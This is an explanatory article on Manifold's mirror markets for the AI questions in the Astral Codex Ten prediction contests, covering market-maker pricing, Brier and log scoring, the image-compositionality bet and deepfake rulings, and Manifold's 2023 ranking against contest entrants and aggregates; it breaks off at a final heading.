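# Manifold's copies of the AI questions in the Astral Codex Ten prediction contests, 2023–2025

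## How the contests and the copied markets worked

Astral Codex Ten (ACX) is the blog of Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and essayist. Since 2022 its readers have competed each year to assign probabilities to events in the coming twelve months, including wars, elections, share prices and advances in artificial intelligence. Manifold is a prediction market, a website where people bet on future events, mainly with a play currency called mana (M). Its traders bet on copies of the contest questions, known as mirror markets. One can read a mirror market's price as a probability and compare it with the entrants' forecasts, taking some care over how the price was formed and which day it is from.

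### From a blogger's list to a shared benchmark

Alexander began by testing himself, publishing a list of predictions for each year from 2014 and scoring it when the year was over, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). Such a list shows whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student at Harvard, gave the example of someone who picks a team at random before every basketball game and gives it a 50% chance of winning. Those forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless. To see who knows more, several people have to forecast the same events under the same scoring rule.

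Marks and Eric Neyman, a graduate student at Columbia, turned the list in Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022* into a contest. Entrants forecast the same public events as Alexander. They could spend at most five minutes researching each question and could not look at prediction markets. A question left blank counted as Alexander's own forecast. One question on the list was whether AI would discover a drug promising enough for clinical trials. The news site Vox had put the probability at 85%, and Alexander kept that number. In total, 508 people gave probabilities on 71 questions.

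Marks and Neyman also found market prices for 61 of those questions, and Astral Codex Ten (2023) reported that the prices beat 506 of the 508 entrants. Traders could research for as long as they liked, which makes the result less impressive. But most of the prices came from Manifold markets with fewer than ten participants, on a site only a few months old. Marks and Neyman thought the most likely reason for the result was self-selection, since people tend to bet on questions they know something about, while most contest entrants answered everything.

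The next contest was meant as a fairer test. Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest* presented 50 questions as a common standard for comparing forecasters and forecasting sites. Manifold and Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probability estimates without betting, had both agreed to use the questions. Entrants gave each event a chance from 1% to 99%. Those who answered at least a quarter of the questions could skip the rest and receive an average score for them.

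The 2023 contest had two stages. In Blind Mode, open until 10 January 2023, entrants were again limited to five minutes per question and could not consult markets or other people's answers. Alexander then released all the Blind answers without names. Full Mode entrants had until 1 February and could use those answers, market prices, their own research and anything else. Astral Codex Ten counted 3,295 Blind entries, and about 460 people entered Full Mode. The second stage answered the objection to the 2022 comparison, because Full Mode entrants had as much freedom as traders. But their entries are not independent of the market, because they may have started from its prices.

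Under the rules in Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022), Alexander would make the final ruling on every question on his blog, and he would drop any question whose event happened before a stage closed. In 2022 a participant pointed out mistaken rulings after the prize emails had gone out, and the corrections changed third, fourth and fifth place. A reader commenting on the 2023 announcement at Astral Codex Ten listed seven questions on which the main uncertainty was how the evaluator would rule, and four were about AI.

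### The ACX Bot account

An account named ACX Bot, which is older than the 50-question set, posted the mirror markets on Manifold. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, written shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Alexander noted that the bot had copied all of his predictions for that year. Accrue, a site that lists the markets of individual Manifold creators, shows the numbered questions of 2023 alongside two from 2022, on whether GameStop's share price would still be above $100 and whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would be above $5,000. These two are numbered 11 and 13, their places on Alexander's personal list.

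The bot's 2022 questions came from a list that Alexander had written for himself. The first copies of a set designed for comparison were for 2023, and they drew more people. *Who Predicted 2023?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) reports between 80 and 1,500 traders in each market, with an average of around 150. The market with the most traders was about whether Vladimir Putin would still be president of Russia at the end of the year.

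### How a Manifold price forms

In a yes/no market on Manifold, a YES share pays M1 if the event happens and a NO share pays M1 if it does not, so a pair of one YES and one NO share is always worth M1. If YES shares cost M0.40, a trader who thinks the event is more than 40% likely expects to gain by buying them, so the price can be read as a probability.

Manifold users can trade without waiting for someone to take the other side of the bet. Manifold fills each order first from limit orders, which are standing offers by other users to trade at a stated probability, and then from an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and always offers a price. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, in yes/no markets created after 15 March 2022 the program keeps a weighted geometric mean of its two holdings constant, with weights that depend on the probability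 at which the creator opened the market. If a market opened at 50%, the weights are equal, so the program keeps the product of the two holdings constant, and the price of YES is the number of NO shares in the pool divided by the total number of shares.

*prediction_market*, a small software library that reproduces this formula, includes an example trade simple enough to work out by hand. The pool holds 3 YES and 2 NO shares, so their product is 6 and the price of YES is 2/5, or 40%.

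- A trader bets M1 on YES. The market maker turns the M1 into one new YES share and one new NO share, and the pool now holds 4 YES and 3 NO.
- The product has to return to 6, so the trader receives x YES shares, where (4 − x) × 3 = 6. This gives x = 2.
- The pool is left with 2 YES and 3 NO, and the price is 3/5, or 60%.

The trader has paid M0.50 per share, halfway between the old price and the new one. The two shares pay M2 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so the bet makes sense only for someone who thinks the event is more than 50% likely. (Manifold's guide also lists a fee, which would be M0.04 here.) A trader who thinks the probability is 60% has no reason to buy more, since the next share would cost more than M0.60.

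A purchase moves the price less when the pool is larger. With 300 YES and 200 NO shares, the same M1 would lift the price only from 40% to about 40.2%. Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* explains that every market starts with a small subsidy and that the pool grows as more people trade. The price can still be easy to move after a large volume of bets, because those bets are already locked in against each other and a new order can trade only against the market maker or the limit orders open at that moment.

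### Why a price can differ from what traders believe

A trader can't use mana bet on a year-long question for anything else until the question resolves. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, an essay by a critic of the site's rules, analyzes the effect on a trader who values a later payoff less than the same payoff today. If M1 at the end of the year is worth δ today to a trader who believes the probability of YES is p, a YES share is worth δp to that trader and a NO share is worth δ(1 − p).

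If δ = 0.95 and everyone believes a long shot is 2% likely, YES is worth buying only below 1.9%. NO is worth buying only below M0.931, which means a YES price above 6.9%. Nobody gains by trading between those two prices, so the market can stay at 6% for months even though everyone believes the chance is 2%. For an event that everyone thinks is 50% likely, the gap is just as wide but centered on 50%, from 47.5% to 52.5%. The distortion is therefore lopsided at the extremes, where it keeps the prices of long shots too high and those of near-certainties too low.

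Alexander saw the effect in Manifold's first weeks, when a market gave the actor Dwayne Johnson a 15% chance of winning a presidential election almost three years away. He thought traders were unwilling to tie up their starting M1,000 for so long. An Astral Codex Ten reader made a similar point about short markets. A question on whether the sun will explode tomorrow might stay at about 5%, because traders would earn only a tiny return by correcting the last few points and have better uses for their mana.

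Manifold tried to ease the problem with loans. An early version lent traders back some of their stake every week, and a later one lent back 1% of the remaining stake each day, to be repaid when the market resolved. According to the essay on the loan system, this helps only a little. For a trader who discounts by 1% a day, a fair M100 coin-flip bet that lasts a week is worth −M6.8 without loans and −M6.6 with them. Few people can be that impatient, and the loss is smaller for more patient traders, but with loans it never quite disappears.

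Thin trading also causes errors, since one confident person can move the price a long way in a small pool and there may be nobody around to move it back. Having many traders doesn't always prevent errors, though. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Manifold's market on the question was the largest on the site, yet it stood at 36% while the main forecasts elsewhere ranged from about 48% to 60%. Alexander spent some mana to correct it, but the price went straight back, and he had no explanation. This is a single case from when the site was very new, but it suggests that a gap of a few points between a mirror market and another forecast may not mean much.

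### How the scores work

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, with 0 meaning perfect accuracy and 1 perfect inaccuracy (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*). A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

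Some authors reverse the score's sign so that higher is better. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) does this, and also adds up the squared gaps for all possible outcomes and halves the sum. For a yes/no question, this gives the same figures with a minus sign in front.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it. Here higher is better, and 0 is the best possible. (The organisers of the 2022 contest dropped the minus sign and called the result log loss.) The two rules mostly agree about ordinary forecasts and part ways over confident mistakes:

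| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

A wrong forecast made at 99% gets twice the penalty of one made at 70% under the Brier score, and nearly four times the penalty under the log score. A wrong forecast at 100% would get an infinite log penalty, which is one good reason for the form to cap forecasts at 99%.

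The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. It subtracts the others' average log score from the forecaster's and multiplies the difference by 100. When everyone else forecasts 50%, a forecast of 70% scores about +34 if the event happens and −51 if it does not. When everyone else forecasts 90%, the same 70% scores about −25 if the event happens, because it was less confident than the other forecasts.

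Accounts differ on which scoring rule decided the 2023 contest. An entrant's page, *ACX 2023 prediction contest* (2024), names the Brier score, and the entry form had apparently said the contest would "probably" use it. Alexander's results post, which is the better authority, says that Neyman used the Metaculus scoring function. The post defines the median entrant's score as 0, which suggests a relative score of the peer type. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* later acknowledged that the criteria were ambiguous and that a second way of calculating the scores produced different winners.

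The Brier and log scores both reward honesty on average. Someone who believes 70% and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.21, against 0.29 if they claim 99%. Prizes for the top places weaken this incentive, because bold answers give an entrant a better chance of coming first, with some luck. Ryan Kupyn, who won in 2022, said he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. Manifold pays for each correct share, whatever the other traders earn, so its traders have less reason to exaggerate. The median or average of all entrants is therefore a better benchmark for a market than the top entrants are.

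### Why the date of a price matters

A contest entry is fixed at the deadline, but a market keeps trading until the question resolves, and by December most of the uncertainty is gone. Bitcoin rose from around $16,500 to about $43,000 during 2023, and Alexander found that its finish above $30,000 was among the year's biggest surprises for forecasters. Yet Accrue shows ACX Bot's market on that question at 98%. Scored as a forecast, that probability would get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, but it wouldn't show what traders believed in January.

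Only early market prices are therefore comparable with contest entries, and even a few weeks can matter. Blind Mode opened in December, so some entries were weeks old when it closed, and Full Mode entrants had 22 more days of news. A reader of the 2023 announcement proposed deciding in advance when to take the market price, for example at midnight GMT on 1 February, or averaging the price over an interval. Alexander's ranking, which put Manifold above most individual entrants but below the average of their forecasts, used a figure between the market's January and February scores. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former trader, quoted prices from mid-February in his *2023 prediction evaluations*, two weeks after Full Mode closed. Metaculus, which ran the 2024 contest, announced beforehand that it would take a snapshot of all standing forecasts at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 21 January.

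## The AI questions of 2023: prices and outcomes

Five of the 50 questions for 2023 were about AI: whether OpenAI would release GPT-4, whether an image generator would win a bet Alexander made, whether a damaging deepfake would reach a front page, whether an AI would win a programming competition, and whether someone would release a video counterpart to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. A sixth question, about self-driving taxis, is close enough to include. Three of the six events happened.

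### Prices in mid-February

Mowshowitz went through the questions in mid-February 2023, comparing Manifold's prices with the Metaculus forecasts and then betting. His bets moved most of the prices because the markets were small, so the prices before and after his trades need to be distinguished.

The price before his purchase can be estimated from the price after it and his eventual profit. On GPT-4 he spent M500 on YES, which took the market to 91%, and he finished M58 ahead. He must have held about 558 shares, bought at average odds of 500 to 58, or 8.6 to 1. Under Manifold's pricing formula, in a market that opened at 50%, the average odds of a purchase are the geometric mean of the odds before and after it. The odds after his purchase were 10.1 to 1, so the odds before it were 8.6² / 10.1, or about 7.3 to 1, a price of 88%.

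This assumes that he made a single purchase and that no limit orders affected the price. He mentioned the starting prices of three questions outside AI. They were 40%, 28% and 88%, and the method gives 41%, 29% and 91%, so it seems accurate to within a few points. Asterisks in the table mark prices estimated this way.

| Question | Outcome | Manifold before his trade | Manifold after | Metaculus | Brier, Manifold before | Brier, Manifold after | Brier, Metaculus |
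|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Yes | 88%* | 91% | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Image model wins Alexander's bet | No | about 71% | about 71% | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Self-driving taxi, Oakland to San Francisco | No | 24%* | 21% | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |
| Damaging deepfake on a front page | Yes | above 39% | 39% | about 35% | below 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| AI wins a programming competition | No | below 42% | 42% | – | below 0.18 | 0.18 | – |
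| "DALL-E, but for videos" | Yes | 82%* | 85% | low 90s | 0.03 | 0.02 | about 0.01 |

Manifold was closer to the outcome on the deepfake question, and Metaculus was closer on the video question. Manifold was probably at least as close as Metaculus on the programming competition question. The event didn't happen, and Metaculus' forecast seems to have been higher, because Mowshowitz described Manifold's price as catching up to it. For the other three questions, Metaculus' pages show the last Community Prediction, which is too late for a fair comparison.

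Manifold's average Brier score over the six questions was about 0.19, not much better than the 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time. Roughly three quarters of the total penalty came from the bet and deepfake questions, the two whose rulings people disputed.

The contest entrants' average forecasts on the AI questions are harder to determine. Anyone could calculate them from the Blind Mode answers released with Astral Codex Ten's *Stage 2 of Prediction Contest*, but Alexander's results post ranks the questions by the entrants' average score and does not give their average probability. None of the AI questions is among the surprises he picked out. Ezra Karger, an economist who outscored all but four entrants, listed six questions on which he differed by more than 15 percentage points from the average of Manifold and a selected group of superforecasters. The video question was the only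 AI question among them, and he did not say in which direction he differed.

### GPT-4, taxis, programming and video

The simplest question was whether OpenAI would release GPT-4 in 2023, as Metaculus' *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4* confirms. It named one company and one product, and left little to interpret. In February the doubt was whether OpenAI would hold the model back, perhaps because of Microsoft's trouble with its new Bing chatbot. Mowshowitz thought neither company would let such worries stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* records. Looking back, Mowshowitz thought the price should have been above 95%.

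The taxi question was nearly as clear. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take…* (2022) was about a self-driving taxi ride from Oakland to San Francisco during rush hour. Driverless cars already carried passengers in the area, but the direct route between the two cities is a freeway across the Bay Bridge. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone would let the cars into heavy traffic there, and he was right. As late as August 2024, Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was only preparing to test driverless freeway trips with its own employees. Traders on Manifold's *Will Waymo give public driverless rides on any SF freeways* were still waiting for a public ride at the end of that year.

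Manifold's 24% looks too high for the taxi question, though locked-up mana may explain some of the excess. With the 5% discount used earlier, a trader who believed the chance was 20% would buy NO only below M0.76, when YES was above 24%. The price could therefore have stayed at 24% even if every trader believed the chance was 20%. Metaculus users had no stake to lock up. Their baseline score was 82.2, about what a constant forecast of 12% would have earned. The baseline score is a log score averaged over the life of the question and scaled so that a constant 50% forecast earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

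A YES on the programming question, Metaculus' *In 2023 will AI win a programming competition*, required an AI that could win, as well as someone to stage a suitable contest, let the AI enter and get a major news outlet to report the result. A reader at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the "average big tech company employee" mentioned in the detailed criteria probably works in an Amazon warehouse. Mowshowitz put the chance at 50% or more because AI was improving quickly and the hype gave companies a motive to stage such a contest. He bought YES, lost M74 and called himself clearly wrong, since he had seen no sign of such a win even though AI had become remarkably good at coding.

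Metaculus users made much the same mistake. A constant forecast of 31% would have earned their baseline score of 47.2 on this question. They ended the year at 1%, so their forecast must have been above 31% for a good part of the year.

The video question required a tool that could produce clips at least ten seconds long from a description, but the clips did not have to be good. One reader thought this had already happened in 2022, when Google and Meta had working systems, but those systems were not open to the public. Justine Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, wrote in *Why 2023 Was AI Video's Breakout Year* (2024) that no public text-to-video models existed at the start of 2023. A year later, Moore counted dozens of video generation products. Most of them made clips of only three or four seconds, so the ten-second minimum was hard to meet, though at least one tool evidently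 met it.

Mowshowitz had spent M1,000 on YES in February. The price before his trade was about ten points below both his estimate and the Metaculus forecast. He thought the only serious risk was that Alexander would find the clips not good enough. Mowshowitz himself ended up finding the year's video tools disappointing and rather useless, but he was sure they counted.

### The compositionality bet

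An image generator has to combine the parts of a description correctly, an ability known as compositionality. DALL-E 2, the leading generator of early 2022, was bad at it. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix such errors within months. A reader called Vitor replied that the errors showed the lack of an internal model of the world, and in June 2022 the two bet $100.

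Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available model five prompts and generate ten images for each:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- in digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
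- in 3D, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, would settle any disagreement.

Alexander announced after three months that he had won, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had persuaded researchers and testers to run the prompts on newer models, and he counted three successes for Google's Imagen: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google did not allow Imagen to draw people, so the prompts asked for robots. Alexander accepted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer because he thought asking for a robot had made the farmer harder to draw.

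Many of his readers disagreed, and Edwin Chen offered a ruling. Chen runs Surge AI, a company that employs people to judge the output of AI models. Surge AI had ten of these workers rate each image:

- Nine of the ten accepted the best image of the cat.
- They split five to five on the llama, because some took the supposed bell for a globe or doubted that it was attached.
- None of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer, they did not think it was inside a cathedral, and most of the balls looked orange.

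Chen counted one clear success and concluded that the bet was still on. Alexander agreed to wait.

Chen had also shown his workers the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. Chen presented this exercise as a bit of fun, but Mowshowitz took it as a clue to how Chen would rule in future. He thought Chen was really testing whether a stranger could reconstruct the description from the image, which is harder to satisfy than whether the image matches the description.

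All this was public before the market opened. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) made Chen's satisfaction part of the question, so forecasters had three months' notice that he was strict. In mid-February Mowshowitz bet M270 on NO against another trader's limit order at 71%, mainly because he didn't expect Chen to give in easily.

Chen's ruling came on 8 January 2024. As Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, explained, his team generated ten images per prompt with OpenAI's newer DALL-E 3 and ten with its competitor Midjourney, and five workers rated them. All 50 Midjourney images failed. DALL-E 3 did better:

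| Prompt | Correct DALL-E 3 images out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Cat | 9 |
| Farmer | 2 |
| Astronaut | 0, with two close |
| Llama | 0 |
| Raven | 0 |

That made two prompts out of five. If Chen had accepted either of the two close astronaut images, the question would have resolved YES. In one, the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but the lipstick was hard to make out. Chen admitted that failing them might be controversial. He supported his decision by showing both images to workers who did not know the prompt, which was much the same test that Mowshowitz had worried about eleven months earlier. The workers described the first fox as floating. In the second image, one of them saw a cherry in the fox's mouth and another saw a tongue.

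The Manifold market's last price was 62%. Accrue lists this figure as the resolution, which could be mistaken for a partial resolution, a ruling that pays YES holders 62% of the full amount. Mowshowitz saw the market at 62% while waiting for the judge, and Alexander later described the figure as the probability traders had given to a favorable ruling. On Metaculus the question resolved No, with a last Community Prediction of 90%. The closing Brier scores are 0.38 for Manifold and 0.81 for Metaculus. Both crowds wrongly favored Yes, but Metaculus users were far more confident, even though they too could have read Chen's earlier verdict.

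Some traders were angry, and a few insulted Chen. But a little testing would have shown that the result was in doubt. Before the ruling, Mowshowitz made two images per prompt with DALL-E 3. One prompt clearly succeeded, one could go either way, one might have succeeded with more attempts, and two probably failed. His guess that the next version of Midjourney would pass looks wrong, given Chen's 50 failures.

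The bet itself continued, and in late 2024 a reader tried the prompts on Google's Imagen 3 and found the results fairly convincing, though *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* warned that a grader that strict might still say the basketball was not red enough. Alexander would have given similar images three out of five, but he could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run its full term. On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got all five right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the ball as red because the whole image had a yellow tint.

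Alexander came to think the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some prompts right more or less by coincidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, conceded that Alexander had won on the specific terms, but in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he disputed the larger claim that AI had mastered compositionality. Forecasters who expected the technology to arrive were right, but the 2023 question resolved NO because it arrived about 17 months too late for Chen.

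### The deepfake ruling

Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage make the…* (2022) was about whether such a deepfake would reach the front page of a major news source. The criteria required the harm to come directly from the victim believing the deepfake. A reader asked about a case in which someone faked a video of Bob committing a crime and the police arrested him. On a literal reading, the serious damage to Bob would not count, because the police, rather than Bob, would have believed the video.

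In other ways the criteria were easy to meet. They set no minimum for the harm, so a minor loss might be enough. Another reader thought a fake video from 2022, in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, called on his soldiers to surrender, arguably qualified already because it had probably upset somebody.

Mowshowitz was puzzled in February that so little had happened, given how good voice copying had become. The main case he had heard of was fake pornography of streamers on the video site Twitch, which would not count because the site that sold it was open about it being fake and nobody involved believed it was real. He estimated the probability at about 35%, the same as Metaculus, and bet M200 on NO, which lowered Manifold's price to 39%.

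The question resolved YES, and Mowshowitz lost M153. He was not sure which article had counted or what damage anyone had suffered, and he doubted that the event had happened in the spirit of the question. He decided not to challenge the ruling on Manifold but asked his readers which case had mattered. Alexander's results post does not name an incident.

Without a named incident, it is hard to judge who forecast this question well. Manifold's 39% gets a better Brier score than Metaculus' 35%, but the difference is small and depends on a ruling that an attentive trader could not reconstruct. If Alexander had ruled the other way, Metaculus would have scored slightly better. Metaculus recorded the resolution only on 5 March 2024, but it resolved the undisputed taxi question on the same day, so the delay is not evidence that Alexander found the case difficult.

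### How much of the price was about the judge

In February, a price of 71% on the image bet could have meant that traders were almost sure of the technology and saw a 75% chance that Chen would agree. It could equally have meant that they were almost sure Chen would agree and saw a 75% chance that the technology would be good enough. The prices at the end of the year are more informative, because by then no new model or deepfake could change the answer. The remaining doubt was mostly about what had already happened and how someone would rule on it.

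One can measure the uncertainty in a price p as p(1 − p), the Brier score a forecaster should expect if the price is right. It is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. The February figures here date from after Mowshowitz's trades, and the year-end figures are Manifold's last prices.

| Question | February price | Doubt | Last price | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image bet | 71% | 0.21 | 62% | 0.24 |
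| Deepfake | 39% | 0.24 | 90% | 0.09 |
| Video | 85% | 0.13 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Programming | 42% | 0.24 | 3% | 0.03 |

Traders on the image bet were slightly less certain after a year of progress in image generation than before it. On the deepfake question, more than a third of the doubt remained after the year's news was in, which Mowshowitz attributed to uncertainty over the ruling. Metaculus users were even less sure, with a last prediction of 75%. The remaining doubt on the video and programming questions was too small to mean much. In February, all four prices reflected uncertainty about what companies would build and what newspapers would print, as well as how the judge would rule. The judge mattered a good deal on two of the questions, the two on which Manifold scored worst.

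The AI questions were especially prone to this problem. Of the seven questions the reader listed as depending on the evaluator, four were among the six considered here: the image bet, the deepfake, the programming competition and the video tool. The other three, on a cease-fire in Ukraine, companies accepting cryptocurrency and a new variant of COVID, came from the remaining 44 questions.

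## How the market ranked against entrants and aggregates in 2023

In 2024 Alexander ranked Manifold, Metaculus and several averages against entrants in the 2023 contest. The ranking covers all fifty questions, so the AI questions carry only about an eighth of the weight. Astral Codex Ten reported each result as a percentile of the entrants, based on Neyman's scores. The 2022 percentiles in the table come from Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023).

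| Forecast | 2022 percentile | 2023 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 84 | 70 |
| Manifold (in 2022, mostly Manifold) | 99.5 | 89 |
| Participant aggregate | 84 | 95 |
| Superforecaster aggregate | 97 | between 95 and 98 |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | – | 98 |
| Metaculus | – | 99.5 |

Manifold would have finished around 360th among some 3,300 entries, behind the participant aggregate at around 165th and Metaculus at around 16th. Alexander thought Manifold's rank would be good for an individual but was surprisingly bad for a method that pools many people's views.

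Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored slightly better than someone who got the mean score on each, probably because the scoring function penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. More time didn't seem to help much, since the median score in Full Mode was almost the same as in Blind Mode. Alexander therefore combined the two stages.

Samotsvety's ranking calls for some caution. One member made the forecasts and showed them to the others, who didn't object. The team couldn't enter the contest for legal reasons and sent its forecasts in later, so Alexander had to trust that they dated from January. He did, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) he called the result "likely real and repeatable".

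The entry totals in the results post don't add up. It gives about 3,300 for Blind Mode, 460 for Full Mode and 4,215 in total, which is about 455 too many. Someone probably added the Full Mode entries twice, since the exact Blind Mode count was 3,295 and 3,295 + 460 + 460 = 4,215. The true total would then be 3,755, which fits a remark by an Astral Codex Ten volunteer who was about to email 3,700 people their scores. The error hardly affects the ranking, because the places and percentiles Alexander quotes for Blind Mode imply a field of about 3,300.

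### 150 traders against 150 entrants

Alexander's most damaging comparison accounted for crowd size. The markets averaged about 150 traders, and their prices did worse than the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen entrants. Traders had mana at stake and more time for research than most entrants. If they knew at least as much as the entrants, betting combined their knowledge less well than taking the median would have. Alexander wrote that the market mechanism seemed to be "subtracting value" and suggested that someone double-check.

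One reader's spreadsheet compared the forecasts with Manifold's prices at the Blind Mode deadline. The median of the entrants came first, Manifold second and the mean of the entrants last. The reader could not explain why this contradicted Alexander's ranking, in which the mean comfortably beat Manifold.

The two analyses agree that the median beat Manifold, but the reader found a tiny margin. Taking all the questions together, the median gave the year's actual outcomes less than twice the probability that Manifold gave them. The total log scores therefore differ by less than ln 2 (0.69), or about 0.014 per question, which is the difference between giving 71% and 70% to what happened. So the evidence that betting made the forecasts worse is weak. Still, Manifold's traders did no better than a quick poll, which is a disappointing result for Manifold.

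### Karger's combination

Karger, the economist who outscored all but four entrants, is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. He started from Manifold's prices and compared them with the forecasts of superforecasters who had entered Blind Mode. He used two questions to decide which superforecasters to trust on the other 48, keeping only those who gave the S&P 500 share index and Bitcoin each a 30% to 80% chance of rising in 2023. The current price of a heavily traded asset already reflects most of what people know about it, so a forecaster who is nearly certain where it will go is probably overconfident.

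He then adjusted the numbers where he strongly disagreed with both the market and the superforecasters. He also gave the superforecasters less weight on questions where news had broken since they answered. This made good use of the market, because Manifold's prices kept moving after the Blind Mode answers were fixed.

A reader objected that beating Metaculus was less impressive than it looked because Karger could see its forecasts. Alexander agreed, but pointed out that most other Full Mode entrants had the same advantage and still did worse than Metaculus. Karger had also come 7th of 508 in 2022, which makes luck a less likely explanation. His method may not fully explain his result, though. Douglas Campbell, an economist who runs his own prediction market, got the highest score. He said he did little research and looked at Metaculus for a few questions.

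### Why Manifold did worse

Manifold's defenders mostly blamed its small size. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Manifold user argued that most of the site's later top traders had not joined by early 2023 or had too little mana to move prices. The creator of a Manifold market on a 2024 rematch made a similar argument but conceded that there were structural reasons too. But the 2022 markets were much smaller and beat almost everyone, so size can't be the whole explanation unless the 2022 result was largely luck.

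The distribution of mana may matter more than the number of traders. A market gives more weight to traders with more mana, whereas an average weights every entrant equally. This is an advantage if people get rich by forecasting well. The critic who began the forum debate pointed out that Manifold also gave out mana for asking popular questions, and that people could win it in markets about how much other rich traders would spend. A Manifold user replied that later changes had ended most of this, but those changes came too late for the 2023 contest.

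One reader of the results gave the example of question 14, apparently the one about whether China would confirm 25 million COVID cases. A single trader at one point owned most of the YES shares and pushed the price to about 90%, but the answer was no. On that question, a price of 90% gives a log score 1.6 points lower than a price of 50%, a difference more than twice the whole margin between Manifold and the median entrant. However, the price may not have been that high when Alexander took his figures, and the entrants also seem to have done badly on this question.

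#### A lean towards YES

The forum critic also noted that events happened less often than Manifold's prices implied. A Manifold user found the same bias in the site's full history, but no sign of it in markets from July 2023 on. The bias was therefore probably present when the contest began.

Mowshowitz's trades support this. In *2024 ACX Predictions* (2024), he reported winning on 30 of the contest's markets and losing on 12, and his average gain and average loss were both M185. He won 71% of the time, while the prices he first paid implied 58%. His notes on the trades suggest that most of the advantage came from betting on NO. He won about 21 times and lost 5 on NO, and won about 10 times and lost 7 on YES.

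If the prices had been right and the questions unrelated, Mowshowitz would have had about a 5% chance of winning 30 or more, which is suggestive but not conclusive. He thought he might have benefited from a year in which little happened outside AI. Several of his profits also came from bets he added later in the year.

Exciting possibilities may attract more buyers than sellers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), Alexander discussed another market that had risen too high, even though several of Manifold's best traders had bet on NO. Prices on the real-money sites Polymarket and Kalshi had also reached the 40s or 50s, so he did not blame play money. He concluded that there was too little well-informed money to outweigh the enthusiasts.

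The contest entrants also overestimated dramatic events. On average, they gave Ukraine a 44% chance of taking Luhansk and a 34% chance of taking Sevastopol, and gave Russia a 33% chance of taking Zaporizhzhia. None of the three cities changed hands. A lean towards YES therefore helps explain why Manifold did worse than Metaculus, but is less useful for explaining why it did worse than the average entrant.

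#### Locked-up mana and the date of the price

Some prices also stayed too high because correcting them meant locking up mana until December. Mowshowitz was confident that the chance of a nuclear weapon being used was below Manifold's 4%, but he bet only M100 on NO, and a year later he had made M4. This effect is too small to explain the larger gaps. In mid-February, the chance that trouble at a Ukrainian nuclear plant would force an evacuation was 40% on Manifold and 20% on Metaculus. As on the taxi question, locked-up mana could account for only about four points of the 20-point gap.

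Mowshowitz also complained that prices fell too slowly as the year passed without the predicted event. If an event is equally likely on any day and has a 24% chance on 10 January, the chance should be about 13% by July if it hasn't happened yet. He made some easy profits from traders who ignored this, but their mistake can't have hurt Manifold's ranking much, because the ranking uses prices from January and February. Over the 22 days between the two contest deadlines, the same probability should fall only from 24% to 23%.

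News could move a price much further in those weeks. The Luhansk market was near 50% for part of early January and at 28% by mid-February. The lower price gives a log score 0.36 better, about half the total margin that the reader found between Manifold and the median entrant. Alexander used a figure between the market's January and February scores. Nearly nine in ten entries were due by 10 January, so this choice probably made Manifold look better than it should, and it doesn't explain the shortfall.

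### Metaculus' lead outside the contest

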